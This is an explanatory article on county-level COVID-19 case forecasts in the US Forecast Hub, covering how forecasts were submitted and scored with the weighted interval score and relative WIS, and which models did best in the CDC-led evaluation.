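# Which county-level COVID-19 forecasting models performed best in the US Forecast Hub evaluations, and what the comparisons show

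## What were modellers asked to predict for each county?

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub was a public archive of short-term forecasts of the US epidemic. The Reich Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched it in April 2020 in partnership with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Universities, companies, government laboratories and a few private individuals submitted predictions every week in a standard format. The Hub time-stamped each file so that anyone could later check what a team had predicted and when. By 3 May 2022, it held more than 92 million individual predictions from 110 models (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*).

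The Hub first collected forecasts of deaths and hospitalisations for states and the whole country. In July 2020 it added new cases, the only measure for which it accepted county forecasts. The US has a little over 3,100 counties.

County forecasts were appealing because officials act locally and cases in a county can fall while the national total rises. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, the CDC-led evaluation of the Hub's case forecasts, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) argue that local forecasts are more likely to reflect local conditions and to motivate local mitigation. According to CDC's *Behind the Model*, public health agencies used case forecasts during the pandemic to follow the situation, to decide when and how strictly to impose measures such as distancing, and to allocate medical resources. The public could see the forecasts too. In January 2021,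 CDC's web page *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2021) carried a forecast that the country would probably report between 1.3 and 2.4 million new cases in the week ending 6 February, along with a downloadable 533-page file of charts for states and counties.

### The target

For each county it covered, a team had to predict the number of new COVID-19 cases that would be reported in a given epidemiological week, the CDC's standard week, which runs from Sunday to Saturday. Teams could forecast up to eight weeks ahead, but the Hub's own combined forecast stopped at four, and the evaluations use only the forecasts for one to four weeks ahead.

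Modellers were asked to predict reported cases; nobody observed the true number of infections in a county. The Hub judged forecasts against case counts that the Center for Systems Science and Engineering at Johns Hopkins University gathered from state and local health departments. Those counts were dated by when a case was reported, not when the person caught the virus or fell ill. If a health department cleared a backlog of old test results, those cases counted toward the week they were reported, and even a perfect model of transmission would not have predicted them.

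The Hub asked teams to give each prediction as seven quantiles. The lowest was at the level 0.025 and the highest at 0.975, with the other five at 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated probability of not exceeding, so the 0.90 quantile is the number of cases that the team thinks the county has a 90% chance of staying at or below. The 0.50 quantile is the median. The other six pair up to form three prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the outcome 50%, 80% and 95% of the time.

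Forecasts of deaths had 23 quantiles and could reach 20 weeks ahead. Cramer and colleagues explain the shorter list for cases as a compromise made necessary by the number of counties. Even in the reduced format, a team that covered every county at four horizons submitted about 88,000 quantile values a week. The shorter list makes the forecasts coarser, above all because it gives no detail in the tails. A team could not record a 1% chance of a tenfold surge in a county, for example. Nor could it record that neighbouring counties were likely to surge together, since the format treats every number separately.

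The predictions also had to be unconditional, meaning that a Hub forecast had to allow for anything that might happen, including changes in policy and behaviour. A projection instead estimates what would happen under a stated condition, such as schools closing. In practice, teams simplified the task. Of the 33 groups in the CDC's January 2021 ensemble, 28 assumed that existing distancing measures would continue for the next four weeks. Four made assumptions about how distancing would change, and the University of Virginia's group combined models of both kinds.

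### One forecast, from submission to outcome

Suppose a team made a forecast for Autauga County, Alabama, on Monday, 1 November 2021, the date of a set of county charts from CDC (2021) that includes Autauga. The dates and rules in this example come from the Hub, but the case numbers are invented.

The team writes a plain spreadsheet file with seven columns: the forecast date, the target, the Saturday that ends the target week, the location, the type of prediction (point or quantile), the quantile level and the value. Autauga's location is its federal county code, 01001. The target is "1 wk ahead inc case", where "inc" is short for incident, meaning new.

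The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's submission instructions define "one week ahead" according to the day of the week on which a forecast is dated. For a forecast dated Sunday or Monday, it means the week that has just begun. A team that dated its forecast Monday 1 November was therefore predicting cases reported from Sunday 31 October to Saturday 6 November, and its four-week target ended on 27 November, 26 days away. If the team had dated its file Tuesday, every target would have been a week later. A "one week ahead" target can end just five days after the forecast date, so this timing matters when interpreting good short-horizon scores.

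For the first of the four weeks, the team's rows for Autauga might contain these values:

| Quantile level | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 20 | 31 | 42 | 55 | 71 | 92 | 125 |

The team uploaded the file to the Hub's public repository on GitHub, where automatic checks confirmed, for example, that the dates matched and the quantile levels were permitted. The checks did not test whether the forecast was sensible. The Hub guaranteed that it would consider files arriving by 3 p.m. Eastern time on Monday for that week's combined forecast. It accepted late files only in special cases, such as a bug in the original, and the team then had to affirm that it had used only data available at the time. These rules make the archive valuable for comparing models, because a method tested after the event can benefit, even by accident, from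 its designers' knowledge of what happened.

The Hub assembled the forecasts on Tuesday morning, and CDC staff reviewed the combined forecast and posted it midweek. Fewer teams forecast counties than states or the nation, because county forecasts were optional. The CDC's chart for Autauga County, Alabama, shows seven named models beside the ensemble, including ones from Facebook, Columbia University and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. The state chart shows fourteen and the national chart eighteen.

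Suppose the Johns Hopkins running total for Autauga is 10,400 on Saturday 30 October and 10,480 on Saturday 6 November, which makes 80 new cases for the week. That is outside the team's 50% interval (42 to 71) but inside its 80% interval (31 to 92), and the median forecast was 25 cases too low. The scoring rule combines such misses and the widths of the intervals into one number.

Subtracting one running total from another could yield a negative number of new cases, because health departments sometimes revised their totals downwards. Lopez and colleagues dropped weeks with negative counts from their main analysis. In the largest counties, negative counts affected fewer than 1% of time points.

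### The baseline and the ensemble

Every comparison includes two forecasts built by the Hub itself. One is the Hub baseline (COVIDhub-baseline), the minimum standard a useful model should beat. Its median forecast for each of the next four weeks is the most recent week's count, so if Autauga County reported 50 cases last week, the median is 50 for all four weeks. The width of its intervals depends on how much the county's counts have changed from week to week in the past, so a county with erratic counts gets wide intervals. The baseline contains no epidemiology, but it is harder to beat than it sounds because case counts often stay roughly the same and its intervals reflect the size of past changes.

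The other is the Hub ensemble, which combines the forecasts that teams submitted. For each county, horizon and quantile level, the Hub took the median of the values from all eligible models. To be eligible, a model had to supply the full set of quantiles and all four horizons. All eligible models counted equally, whatever their past record.

Before 28 July 2020 the Hub combined forecasts by taking their ordinary average instead of their median, according to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's account of its methods. One extreme forecast can distort the average much more than the median. If seven models gave medians for Autauga of 40, 48, 52, 55, 60, 66 and 400, their average would be 103, far above six of the seven, while the middle value would be 55. Combining forecasts by their median tends to cancel out errors peculiar to single models, but it can't remove an error that most of them share. If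 nearly all the models miss a turning point, the ensemble misses it too.

The Hub produced several ensembles with similar names. In this account, "the Hub ensemble" means COVIDhub-4_week_ensemble, the plain median just described. COVIDhub-trained_ensemble used only the ten models with the best scores over the previous twelve weeks and weighted them unequally. COVIDhub-ensemble stopped predicting cases beyond one week ahead in late September 2021 because the longer-range case forecasts had proved unreliable.

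### The kinds of model

The Hub placed no restriction on method, and teams took very different routes to the same seven numbers.

- Compartmental models divide the population into groups, such as people who can still catch the virus, people who are infectious and people who have recovered, and calculate how many move from one group to the next. (Agent-based models, a relative, simulate individual people instead.)
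- Statistical models extend patterns in past data without representing transmission, for instance by predicting next week's count as a weighted sum of recent weeks' counts.
- Machine-learning models also learn from past data, but they fit much more flexible relationships, often from many inputs and many places at once.
- Ensembles combine several forecasts into one, and some teams submitted ensembles of their own.

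The categories are loose, and many teams mixed approaches. Teams gave the Hub brief descriptions of their models, and the Hub did not collect their code, so it is often hard to tell exactly what a model did.

### Why cases are harder to forecast than deaths

The Hub's forecasts of deaths were generally better than its forecasts of cases. Most of the death models beat the baseline, and the ensemble's prediction intervals contained the actual outcome more often for deaths than for cases. The most likely reason is that deaths come weeks after positive tests, so forecasters can use this week's cases to help predict later deaths. They have no established signal of that kind for cases, which are among the first measures to change in traditional public health data.

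Case forecasts appealed to users because cases are an early indicator, but this also left forecasters without an earlier signal to warn them. Lopez and colleagues draw the same inference from French forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalisations, which also did well and generally used local case reports as an input.

Several groups looked for data that would signal changes earlier than reported cases did. Internet searches, medical insurance claims and online surveys modestly improved case forecasts, while using wastewater testing to estimate case counts gave mixed results. The relationship between infections and reported cases also shifted as laboratory capacity changed, home tests spread, and states revised what they counted as a case, so a model could predict infections correctly and still get the reported count wrong.

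### The end of county case forecasting

Teams' first case forecasts date from early July 2020, and the CDC first posted the ensemble on 6 August. The agency stopped on 22 December 2021, after repeated surges in which the prediction intervals missed the actual case counts far too often. The CDC's *COVID-19 forecasts* (2021), a file of state and county charts, is dated 20 December. Lopez and colleagues scored forecasts from 28 July 2020 to 21 December 2021, almost exactly the period when the CDC published them on its site.

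The Hub itself carried on. In the week after the CDC stopped, as COVID-19 Forecast Hub's *2021 12 28 weekly report* (2021) shows, 44 models came in and the Hub still combined case forecasts for counties, states and the nation. It stopped accepting them in the week of 20 February 2023. (The description of an archived copy of the data, from CDC (2026), gives February 2022. That looks like a slip, since the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's list of evaluation reports includes scores for case forecasts up to March 2023.)

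Johns Hopkins stopped collecting the data that had served as truth soon afterwards, on 10 March 2023. Its statement, quoted in Scripps News' *Johns Hopkins halts updates to COVID tracking center*, cited, among other things, the growth of the federal government's own data capacities. The CDC then discontinued its national compilation of weekly case totals when the public health emergency expired on 11 May 2023. Silk, Scobie and colleagues (2023) explain in *COVID-19 Surveillance After Expiration of the Public Health Emergency Declaration* that the totals had become a poor guide to actual infections because laboratory testing had declined and home testing had increased.

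Hospital data were then the only COVID-19 data the CDC still offered by county, according to Axios' *CDC changes COVID data reporting as public health emergency ends* (2023). But the CDC calculates them for health service areas, each made up of one or more counties that share hospitals, and assigns the result to every county in the area. Records of individual cases continue, but there is no longer a national weekly series like the one the Hub used.

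The original Hub stopped accepting submissions on 1 May 2024. A successor with the same name now runs under the CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics. It collects forecasts of hospital admissions and, since June 2025, of the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19. These forecasts cover the nation, states and territories, but not counties. In CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts*, updated on 16 October 2026, twelve modelling groups contributed admissions forecasts, and the ensemble forecast was about 3,600 admissions nationally for the week ending 24 October, with a 95% interval from 2,500 to 5,800.

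The Hub no longer collects county forecasts. County submissions were optional, so many models are missing forecasts for some weeks or counties. Any ranking therefore needs a fair way to compare a team that forecast every county through the worst surges with one that submitted nothing during some of those surges.

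## How is a county forecast scored?

Evaluators rank the teams in two steps. They first score each forecast by how far it was from the count the county later reported. They then combine millions of these scores into one figure per team, even though some forecasts are missing. Both steps involve choices that can change which team ranks first.

The invented forecast for Autauga County illustrates the first step. Its seven quantiles were 20, 31, 42, 55, 71, 92 and 125, and the county reported 80 cases.

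### Scoring the median alone

The simplest score uses only the median. The team's median was 55, so its absolute error was 25 cases. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of such errors over N forecasts, where y is the reported count and m is the median forecast:

MAE = (1/N) × sum of |y − m|

MAE is measured in cases, which makes it easy to read. A team minimizes its expected MAE by submitting its honest median. But MAE ignores the other six quantiles, so a team that put Autauga's 95% interval at 54 to 56 would get the same MAE as the team that put it at 20 to 125 with the same median.

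An error of 25 cases is also serious in one county and trivial in another. Percentage error adjusts for this by dividing the error by the reported count, |y − m| / y, which gives 31% for Autauga. It works badly for county forecasts because small counties often reported few cases or none. If a county reports no cases, the formula divides by zero. If a county reports one case and the forecast was three, the error is 200%, the same as for a forecast of 30,000 in a county that reports 10,000.

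Percentage error also favours low forecasts, because a forecast that is too low can be at most 100% wrong, while the error of one that is too high has no limit. Suppose a county is equally likely to report 10, 20 or 60 cases. Forecasting the median, 20, gives an expected error of 56%, while forecasting 10 gives 44%, so a team scored this way does best by forecasting the lowest outcome. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, advise caution with the measure partly because the forecasts it encourages are neither medians nor means.

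### Coverage

Coverage uses the intervals. It is the share of outcomes that fell inside an interval of a given level:

coverage = (outcomes inside the interval) / (forecasts made)

One forecast is weak evidence of how well a team forecasts, but over thousands of forecasts, its 95% intervals should contain about 95% of the outcomes. If they contain only 70%, the intervals were too narrow, which means the team was overconfident.

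A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, and sharp if its intervals are narrow. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual aim as the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. Coverage measures only calibration, so a team can do well on it with very wide intervals, such as one from zero to the county's whole population, which would always contain the true count.

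*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) compared national forecasts from autumn 2020. For cases in Poland two weeks ahead, a simple time-series model's 95% intervals contained all nine outcomes and its 50% intervals contained five, about as close to 95% and 50% as nine forecasts can get. For the study's median ensemble, the counts were six and two. But the time-series model did worse on the weighted interval score, the main score in the Hub evaluations, averaging 37,980 against the ensemble's 24,620 (lower is better), because its intervals were very wide and its medians were further from the outcomes.

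Coverage also counts a miss by one case the same as a miss by ten thousand. It can average 95% even if the intervals are too wide in quiet weeks and too narrow in surges. And because cases surge in many counties at once, forecasts for those counties tend to miss at the same time, so 3,000 county intervals in one week amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent tests.

### The weighted interval score

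The interval score puts sharpness and misses on one scale. Take an interval that runs from l to u and has a stated probability of 1 − α, so that α is 0.5 for the 50% interval, 0.2 for the 80% interval and 0.05 for the 95% interval. Its score is:

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y lies outside the interval)

The first term penalizes the interval's width. The second penalizes a miss and is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval. The penalty for a miss is steeper at higher confidence levels, adding 4 points for each case by which the outcome misses the 50% interval, 10 for the 80% interval and 40 for the 95% interval.

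Autauga's 50% interval ran from 42 to 71, a width of 29, and the outcome was 9 cases above it, so its interval score is 29 + 4 × 9 = 65. The other two intervals contained the outcome, so their scores are just their widths, 61 and 105.

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the interval scores with the error of the median. Bracher, Ray and colleagues multiply the median's absolute error by ½ and each interval score by α/2, add everything up, and divide by the number of intervals plus ½. For a case forecast, with its three intervals, that gives:

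WIS = [½ × |y − m| + 0.25 × IS(50%) + 0.1 × IS(80%) + 0.025 × IS(95%)] / 3.5

For Autauga the bracket is 12.5 + 16.25 + 6.1 + 2.625 = 37.475, and the WIS is 10.7. (Forecasts of deaths had eleven intervals, so the divisor there is 11.5.)

The weight α/2 cancels the factor 2/α, so each case by which the outcome falls outside an interval adds one point to the bracket. The bracket is therefore half the median's error, plus the distances by which the outcome falls outside each of the three intervals, plus a small penalty for width equal to a quarter of the 50% interval's width, a tenth of the 80% interval's and a fortieth of the 95% interval's.

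WIS is measured in cases, like MAE. If a team submitted the same number for all seven quantiles, the interval widths would be zero and every distance would equal the absolute error, so the WIS would too. Submitting 55 for every quantile for Autauga would have scored 25, but the team lowered its score to 10.7 by stating its uncertainty.

### Pinball loss

Some machine-learning studies report pinball loss, also called quantile loss, which scores one quantile at a time. For a quantile q at level τ:

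pinball loss = τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above q

pinball loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is at or below q

For the 0.90 quantile, pinball loss adds 0.9 for each case by which the outcome exceeds the forecast q, and 0.1 for each case by which it falls below q. Raising q by one case therefore lowers the loss by 0.9 if the outcome turns out higher than q and raises it by 0.1 if not. The expected effects balance when the outcome has a 90% chance of being at or below q, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting what they believe is the 0.90 quantile. A score is called proper if forecasters can't expect to improve it by reporting anything other than their real belief. Pinball loss and WIS are both proper.

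WIS is twice the mean pinball loss over the seven quantiles. Two of these quantiles bound each interval, at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2.

- If the outcome falls inside the interval, the two losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y), which add up to (α/2)(u − l).
- If it lies above u, they add up to (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u), and the case below l is the mirror image.

Either way, the pinball losses at the interval's two endpoints add up to α/2 times the interval score. The median's pinball loss is ½ × |y − m|, so the seven losses add up to the bracket in the WIS formula. WIS divides that total by 3.5, which makes it twice the mean pinball loss. A study that reports mean pinball loss at these seven levels will therefore rank models as WIS does on the same forecasts.

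Earlier forecasting contests, such as the CDC's for seasonal influenza, used the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Seven quantiles don't supply that probability, especially for outcomes beyond the outermost quantiles. The two scores can also rank forecasts differently when both miss badly. Bracher, Ray and colleagues compare a forecast centred on 60 with a sharper one centred on 80, when the outcome is 190. The first gets a better logarithmic score because its tails are slightly heavier, but the second gets a better WIS (87.8 against 103.9) because its quantiles lie nearer to 190. A hospital planning beds with the second forecast would have prepared for more patients.

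One drawback of the WIS is its leniency toward extreme misses. Once an outcome is outside the 95% interval, each further case adds only one point to the score, however unlikely the forecaster had said the outcome was. Even so, forecasters have largely settled on the WIS. *EpiFlow* (2026), which describes a framework for forecasting from wastewater signals, calls it the field's "de facto standard".

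### How a vague forecast can beat a confident one

Suppose a county reported 100 cases last week. Two forecasts for this week have the same median, 100, but different spreads:

- The narrow forecast has quantiles 60, 75, 90, 100, 115, 140 and 180.
- The wide forecast has quantiles 20, 50, 80, 100, 120, 150 and 180.

The table shows their scores for a surge week with 150 reported cases and a quiet week with 105.

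| | Narrow, 150 cases | Wide, 150 cases | Narrow, 105 cases | Wide, 105 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the median's error | 25 | 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Distance outside the 50% interval | 35 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance outside the 80% interval | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance outside the 95% interval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge for width | 15.75 | 24 | 15.75 | 24 |
| Total | 85.75 | 79 | 18.25 | 26.5 |
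| WIS (total / 3.5) | 24.5 | 22.6 | 5.2 | 7.6 |

With 150 cases, the narrow forecast's seven pinball losses are 2.25, 7.5, 15, 25, 26.25, 9 and 0.75. They also add up to 85.75, and twice their mean is 24.5.

In the quiet week, the narrow forecast scores better because neither forecast misses and the wide one has a larger penalty for width. In the surge, the wide forecast's width penalty is still 8.25 points higher, but its penalty for misses is 15 points lower. The narrow forecast has the better WIS for any outcome from 82 to 143, and the wide one has the better WIS for all other outcomes.

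The wide forecast behaves much like the Hub baseline, and it can have a better WIS than a forecast that correctly predicts a rise. Suppose a third team expects a rise and submits 104, 107, 109, 110, 111, 113 and 116. If 150 cases are reported, its median is closer than the other two, so it has the lowest MAE. But all its intervals miss by 34 cases or more, and its WIS is 37.5. Lopez and colleagues give this as the reason the baseline beat most teams while cases were rising or falling. The baseline forecast no change, but with more uncertainty than those teams did.

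### Relative WIS and the weeks a team skipped

The second step, combining scores, is complicated because not every team forecast everything. Suppose model A submits forecasts in an easy week but not in a hard week in the middle of a surge. Its combined score would then reflect only the easy week.

| | Easy week | Hard week | Raw mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | no forecast | 8 |
| Model B | 9 | 30 | 19.5 |
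| Hub baseline | 10 | 40 | 25 |

A scored one point better than B in the only week they both forecast, though the raw means make it look more than twice as good.

Relative WIS was designed for this problem. Lopez and colleagues calculated it with scoringutils, the software package that Bosse, Gruson and colleagues describe. The calculation has three steps.

1. For each pair of models, keep only the forecasts that both made, and divide one mean WIS by the other. A and B share the easy week, so their ratio is 8/9, or 0.89. A and the baseline also share the easy week, and their ratio is 0.80. B and the baseline share both weeks, and their ratio is 19.5/25, or 0.78.
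2. For each model, take the geometric mean of its ratios to every model, including its ratio to itself, which is 1. With three models, that means multiplying three ratios and taking the cube root. A gets 0.893, B gets 0.957 and the baseline gets 1.170. (A geometric mean suits ratios because being twice as bad as one rival and half as bad as another cancel out.)
3. Divide each result by the baseline's. A ends at 0.76, B at 0.82 and the baseline at 1.

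A's lead has shrunk from a factor of more than two in the raw means to about 7%. This is a large improvement, but A still comes first, and part of its lead is unearned. Compared directly with the baseline, B did slightly better than A (0.78 against 0.80). A's final figure is better than 0.80 because the calculation also compares A with the baseline through B. A slightly beat B in the easy week, and B comfortably beat the baseline in the hard week, so A gets some credit for B's result in a week when A submitted nothing.

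When every model has forecast everything, relative WIS is a model's mean WIS divided by the baseline's. A would have needed a score of about 30 in the hard week, as good as B's, to get 0.76 this way. If it had scored 50, its relative WIS would have been 1.16, worse than the baseline. We can't determine from the calculation which would have happened. The result also depends on which other models are included, and without B, A's relative WIS would be 0.80.

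Missing forecasts complicate the county evaluation. LNQ-ens1, a machine-learning ensemble that did well in it, stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Lopez and colleagues limited the problem by including only models that covered at least 75% of the counties in each population group and at least half of the weeks. Rules like these give most pairs of models a good number of forecasts in common, but a model can still meet them after missing a whole wave.

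The German and Polish study set a harsher rule in advance to deter teams from skipping weeks that looked hard to predict. A team that submitted no forecast for a target received the worst score that any other forecaster got for it. In the example, A would receive the baseline's 40 for the hard week, so its mean would be 24, or 0.96 times the baseline's, and B would be well ahead. The study would not have reported A's average, however, because it left out models that missed more than a third of the forecasts. The worst-score rule also penalizes teams that miss forecasts because a server failed or funding ran out.

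For forecasts of deaths, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) added a standardised rank. For each target, the study ranked the models that had forecast that target and rescaled the ranks from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The ranks don't depend on the size of the counts, and they show how often a model was near the top but not how far ahead or behind it was. They also don't solve the problem of skipped weeks. In the example, model A would average 1 and model B 0.75.

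Small differences in relative WIS also need careful interpretation, because the score comes without a margin of error. Standard significance tests assume independent errors, but forecast errors are correlated across places and weeks, so these tests produce too many false positives.

### Counts, rates and logarithms

WIS is measured in cases, so counties with more cases usually have higher scores. Suppose a model forecasts 45,000 cases for a large county that reports 50,000, and zero cases for each of a thousand small counties that report four. If each forecast is treated as a single number, the large county adds 5,000 to the total error and the small counties together add 4,000, even though the large county's forecast was only 10% too low and the others missed every case.

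Relative WIS doesn't remove this effect, because populous counties dominate both mean scores in each of its ratios. It does remove a related distortion in raw averages, where a model that also covers places with almost no cases gets a lower mean because a forecast of nearly zero is easy to get right there. Cramer, Ray and colleagues excluded US territories from their averages for that reason, and excluded the national total because its scores were so large.

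Bracher, Ray and colleagues think the extra weight on large places is right. They argue that a score should penalize forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, and percentage error would treat the two as equal. The extra weight is reasonable for someone who cares about the total burden of an epidemic, but less helpful to an official in a small county, because the overall score contains almost no information about small counties.

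One alternative is to score rates, by dividing forecasts and outcomes by the county's population. This doesn't change how two models compare within a county, because both scores shrink by the same factor. It does change how much each county counts in the average, and it can give small counties too much weight. For example, if a county of 2,000 people reports four cases and the forecast was zero, the error is 200 per 100,000 people. If a county of a million reports 2,400 cases and the forecast was 2,000, the error is 40 per 100,000.

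Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose taking the natural logarithm of forecasts and outcomes before computing the WIS. The score then measures a kind of relative error, because the difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the numbers. Unlike percentage error, it treats forecasts of half and double the outcome as equally wrong.

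Scoring on the log scale also measures how well a model forecast the growth rate. Suppose a county goes from 100 cases to 400 in four weeks, doubling twice. One model forecast 200 (one doubling) and another 800 (three doublings). Both were off by one doubling, so both have an error of 0.69 on the log scale. In counts, the errors are 200 and 400, so the model that underestimated the surge appears twice as accurate.

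Bosse, Abbott and colleagues tested this on forecasts of cases and deaths in 32 European countries, made by seven models between March 2021 and December 2022. When forecasts were scored in counts, a country with ten times as many forecast cases had a WIS about 7.5 times as high. On the log scale, the scores were much more even. For any single forecast, the models ranked in mostly the same order on both scales. Averaging the scores over many forecasts changed the rankings considerably between scales, though the European ensemble ranked first on both. Scoring in counts most heavily penalized models that kept predicting growth after a peak, while the log scale penalized models more than counts did for missing the start of an upswing.

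The European baseline, which works much like the American one, did worse on the log scale because its intervals often reached down to zero, which made them very wide in relative terms. The narrow and wide forecasts above show the same effect. With 150 cases reported, the wide forecast scored better on counts, 22.6 against 24.5. After adding one to every number and taking logarithms, the scores are nearly equal, at 0.196 for the wide forecast and 0.195 for the narrow one. The wide forecast loses its advantage because its 95% interval spans a factor of nine, compared with a factor of three for the narrow one.

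One is added to each count because zero has no logarithm, and the choice of constant affects how much weight small places get. In the European data, a constant of 0.001 gave the smallest countries the most weight, while a very large constant gave almost the same weights as scoring the raw counts. The choice would probably matter even more for US counties, where counts near zero are far more common. Logarithms stop the largest counties from dominating the score, but they can let the smallest dominate instead. With a constant of one, forecasting three cases for a county that reports none gives an error of 1.39, twice the error of forecasting 500 for a county that reports 1,000.

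Any logarithm has to be applied to the forecasts and observed counts before scoring, because the logarithm of a proper score is no longer proper. In a simulation by Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, taking logarithms of the scores favoured forecasts that were too narrow. Lopez and colleagues took logarithms of WIS values in one part of their study, when modelling how scores varied with the phase of the epidemic in each state. They did this to make the calculations stable, and it may have slightly favoured confident models in that analysis. Their relative WIS figures do not use logarithms.

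Lopez and colleagues scored county forecasts in case counts and sorted the counties by population into five equal groups, with boundaries at 8,908, 18,662, 36,742 and 93,230 people. They expected small counties to look easier to forecast simply because they reported so few cases, and grouped the counties to keep this from distorting the averages. Most of their county analyses use only the most populous group, 628 counties with more than 93,230 people each.

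## Which models did best in the main evaluation?

LNQ-ens1, a machine-learning ensemble, had the best record in the main evaluation, and the Hub ensemble came second. Lopez and colleagues found that both had a relative WIS below 1, meaning they beat the Hub baseline, at every scale from the whole country down to the group of smallest counties. But LNQ-ens1's forecasts end in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, while the Hub ensemble's forecasts cover both waves.

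### From 67 teams to 15 county models

Between 28 July 2020 and 21 December 2021, 67 teams sent the Hub 14,960,171 case forecasts. Each forecast is a team's set of predictions for one place, submission date and horizon, so a team that covered every county at four horizons submitted about 12,600 forecasts a week.

Lopez and colleagues ran separate analyses for the nation, for states (with the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands) and for counties. To qualify, a county model had to submit in half of the weeks, cover 75% of the counties in each population group every time it submitted, and provide a complete set of quantiles for each of the four horizons.

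The main evaluation excluded two recently created counties in Alaska, which most teams did not forecast, and the District of Columbia, which some teams treated as a county and others as a state. The table reflects these exclusions.

| Scale | Models that qualified | Forecasts scored | Share of a complete record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 22 | 5,136 | about 79% |
| States and territories | 23 | 280,132 | about 78% |
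| Counties | 15 | 9,415,460 | about 68% |
| Total | | 9,700,728 | |

The last column compares the number of forecasts scored with the number the qualifying models would have made if each had covered every place in all 74 weeks. The county models had the most gaps. A county model could have qualified with only 38% of a complete record, because the rules required only 75% of the counties in half of the weeks. Two models could also have qualified with no weeks in common.

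County forecasts make up 97% of the 9.7 million forecasts scored, but Lopez and colleagues describe them all as state-level in the abstract. The mistake is understandable, because most of the article's detailed results are for states and the nation.

Fifteen is also far fewer than the number of models that ever made county-level forecasts. In *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2025) found 36 models with county-level quantile forecasts that met their criteria. They covered July 2020 to October 2022, a period ten months longer than the main evaluation's. The main evaluation's ranking therefore leaves out many models, some of which may have forecast well for a few months.

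Lopez and colleagues scored forecasts against the Johns Hopkins record as it stood on 2 April 2022, which included corrections that the teams could not have seen when they made their forecasts. In the state data, 721 of 4,241 weeks (17%) contained at least one day that a health department had later revised. Leaving those weeks out hardly changed the results, and neither did leaving out the roughly 3% of weeks with suspicious spikes or dips. Both checks were on state forecasts, and corrections might matter more in a small county, where one batch of late results can multiply a week's count.

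### The fifteen models

The article's appendix lists sixteen county models, but LNQ-ens1 appears twice, once with its letters transposed. That leaves fifteen, including the baseline.

| Model | Submitted by | What the article's text reports |
|---|---|---|
| LNQ-ens1 | the LNQ team | Beat the baseline at every scale |
| COVIDhub-4_week_ensemble (the Hub ensemble) | the Hub | Beat the baseline at every scale |
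| LANL-GrowthRate | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Beat the baseline for states and the nation, lost to it in smaller counties |
| Microsoft-DeepSTIA | Microsoft | Beat the baseline for states and the nation |
| CU-select | Columbia University | Beat the baseline for states and the nation |
| COVIDhub-trained_ensemble | the Hub | Did not beat the Hub ensemble |
| COVIDhub-baseline | the Hub | Equals 1 by definition |
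| CEID-Walk | University of Georgia | No separate county result |
| FAIR-NRAR | Facebook | No separate county result |
| FRBSF_Wilson-Econometric | Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco | No separate county result |
| IowaStateLW-STEM | Iowa State University | No separate county result |
| JHU_IDD-CovidSP | Johns Hopkins University | No separate county result |
| JHU_CSSE-DECOM | Johns Hopkins University | No separate county result |
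| JHUAPL-Bucky | Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | No separate county result |
| UVA-Ensemble | University of Virginia | No separate county result |

CEID-Walk is a second naive model, a random walk with a simple method for removing outliers. Like the baseline, it uses no information about how the virus spreads. The other thirteen models tried to do more than carry the latest count forward.

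### The order

There is no single county ranking of the models. Lopez and colleagues scored the five population groups separately and published the county values of relative WIS as plots in the appendix. The public dashboard that Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group built with the COVID-19 Forecast Hub compared models only for states and the nation. Readers can recompute the county numbers using the code repository for the article, *Evaluation of case forecasts submitted to COVID19 Forecast Hub*, which holds the R scripts, the reference case counts, the county populations and code for fetching the teams' forecasts.

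In the text of the article, LNQ-ens1 ranks first and the Hub ensemble second. Lopez and colleagues write that LNQ-ens1 outperformed all other forecasts by most metrics and was the only one to outperform the Hub ensemble across the metrics they used. These statements cover all the scales together and don't show how large the gap was between first and second or whether LNQ-ens1 came first in each of the five county groups.

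The order below second place is less certain. The models from Los Alamos, Microsoft and Columbia are the most likely to come next, because they beat the baseline for both states and the nation. But most models did worse against the baseline in smaller places, so a good record for states doesn't guarantee one for counties. The Hub ensemble was an exception, with about the same relative WIS at every scale.

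LNQ-ens1 and the Hub ensemble were also the only models that did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory in the analysis. A good average score doesn't guarantee this, because a model can forecast a few large states very well and still do worse than the baseline in a dozen others. Scores varied more between models than between states.

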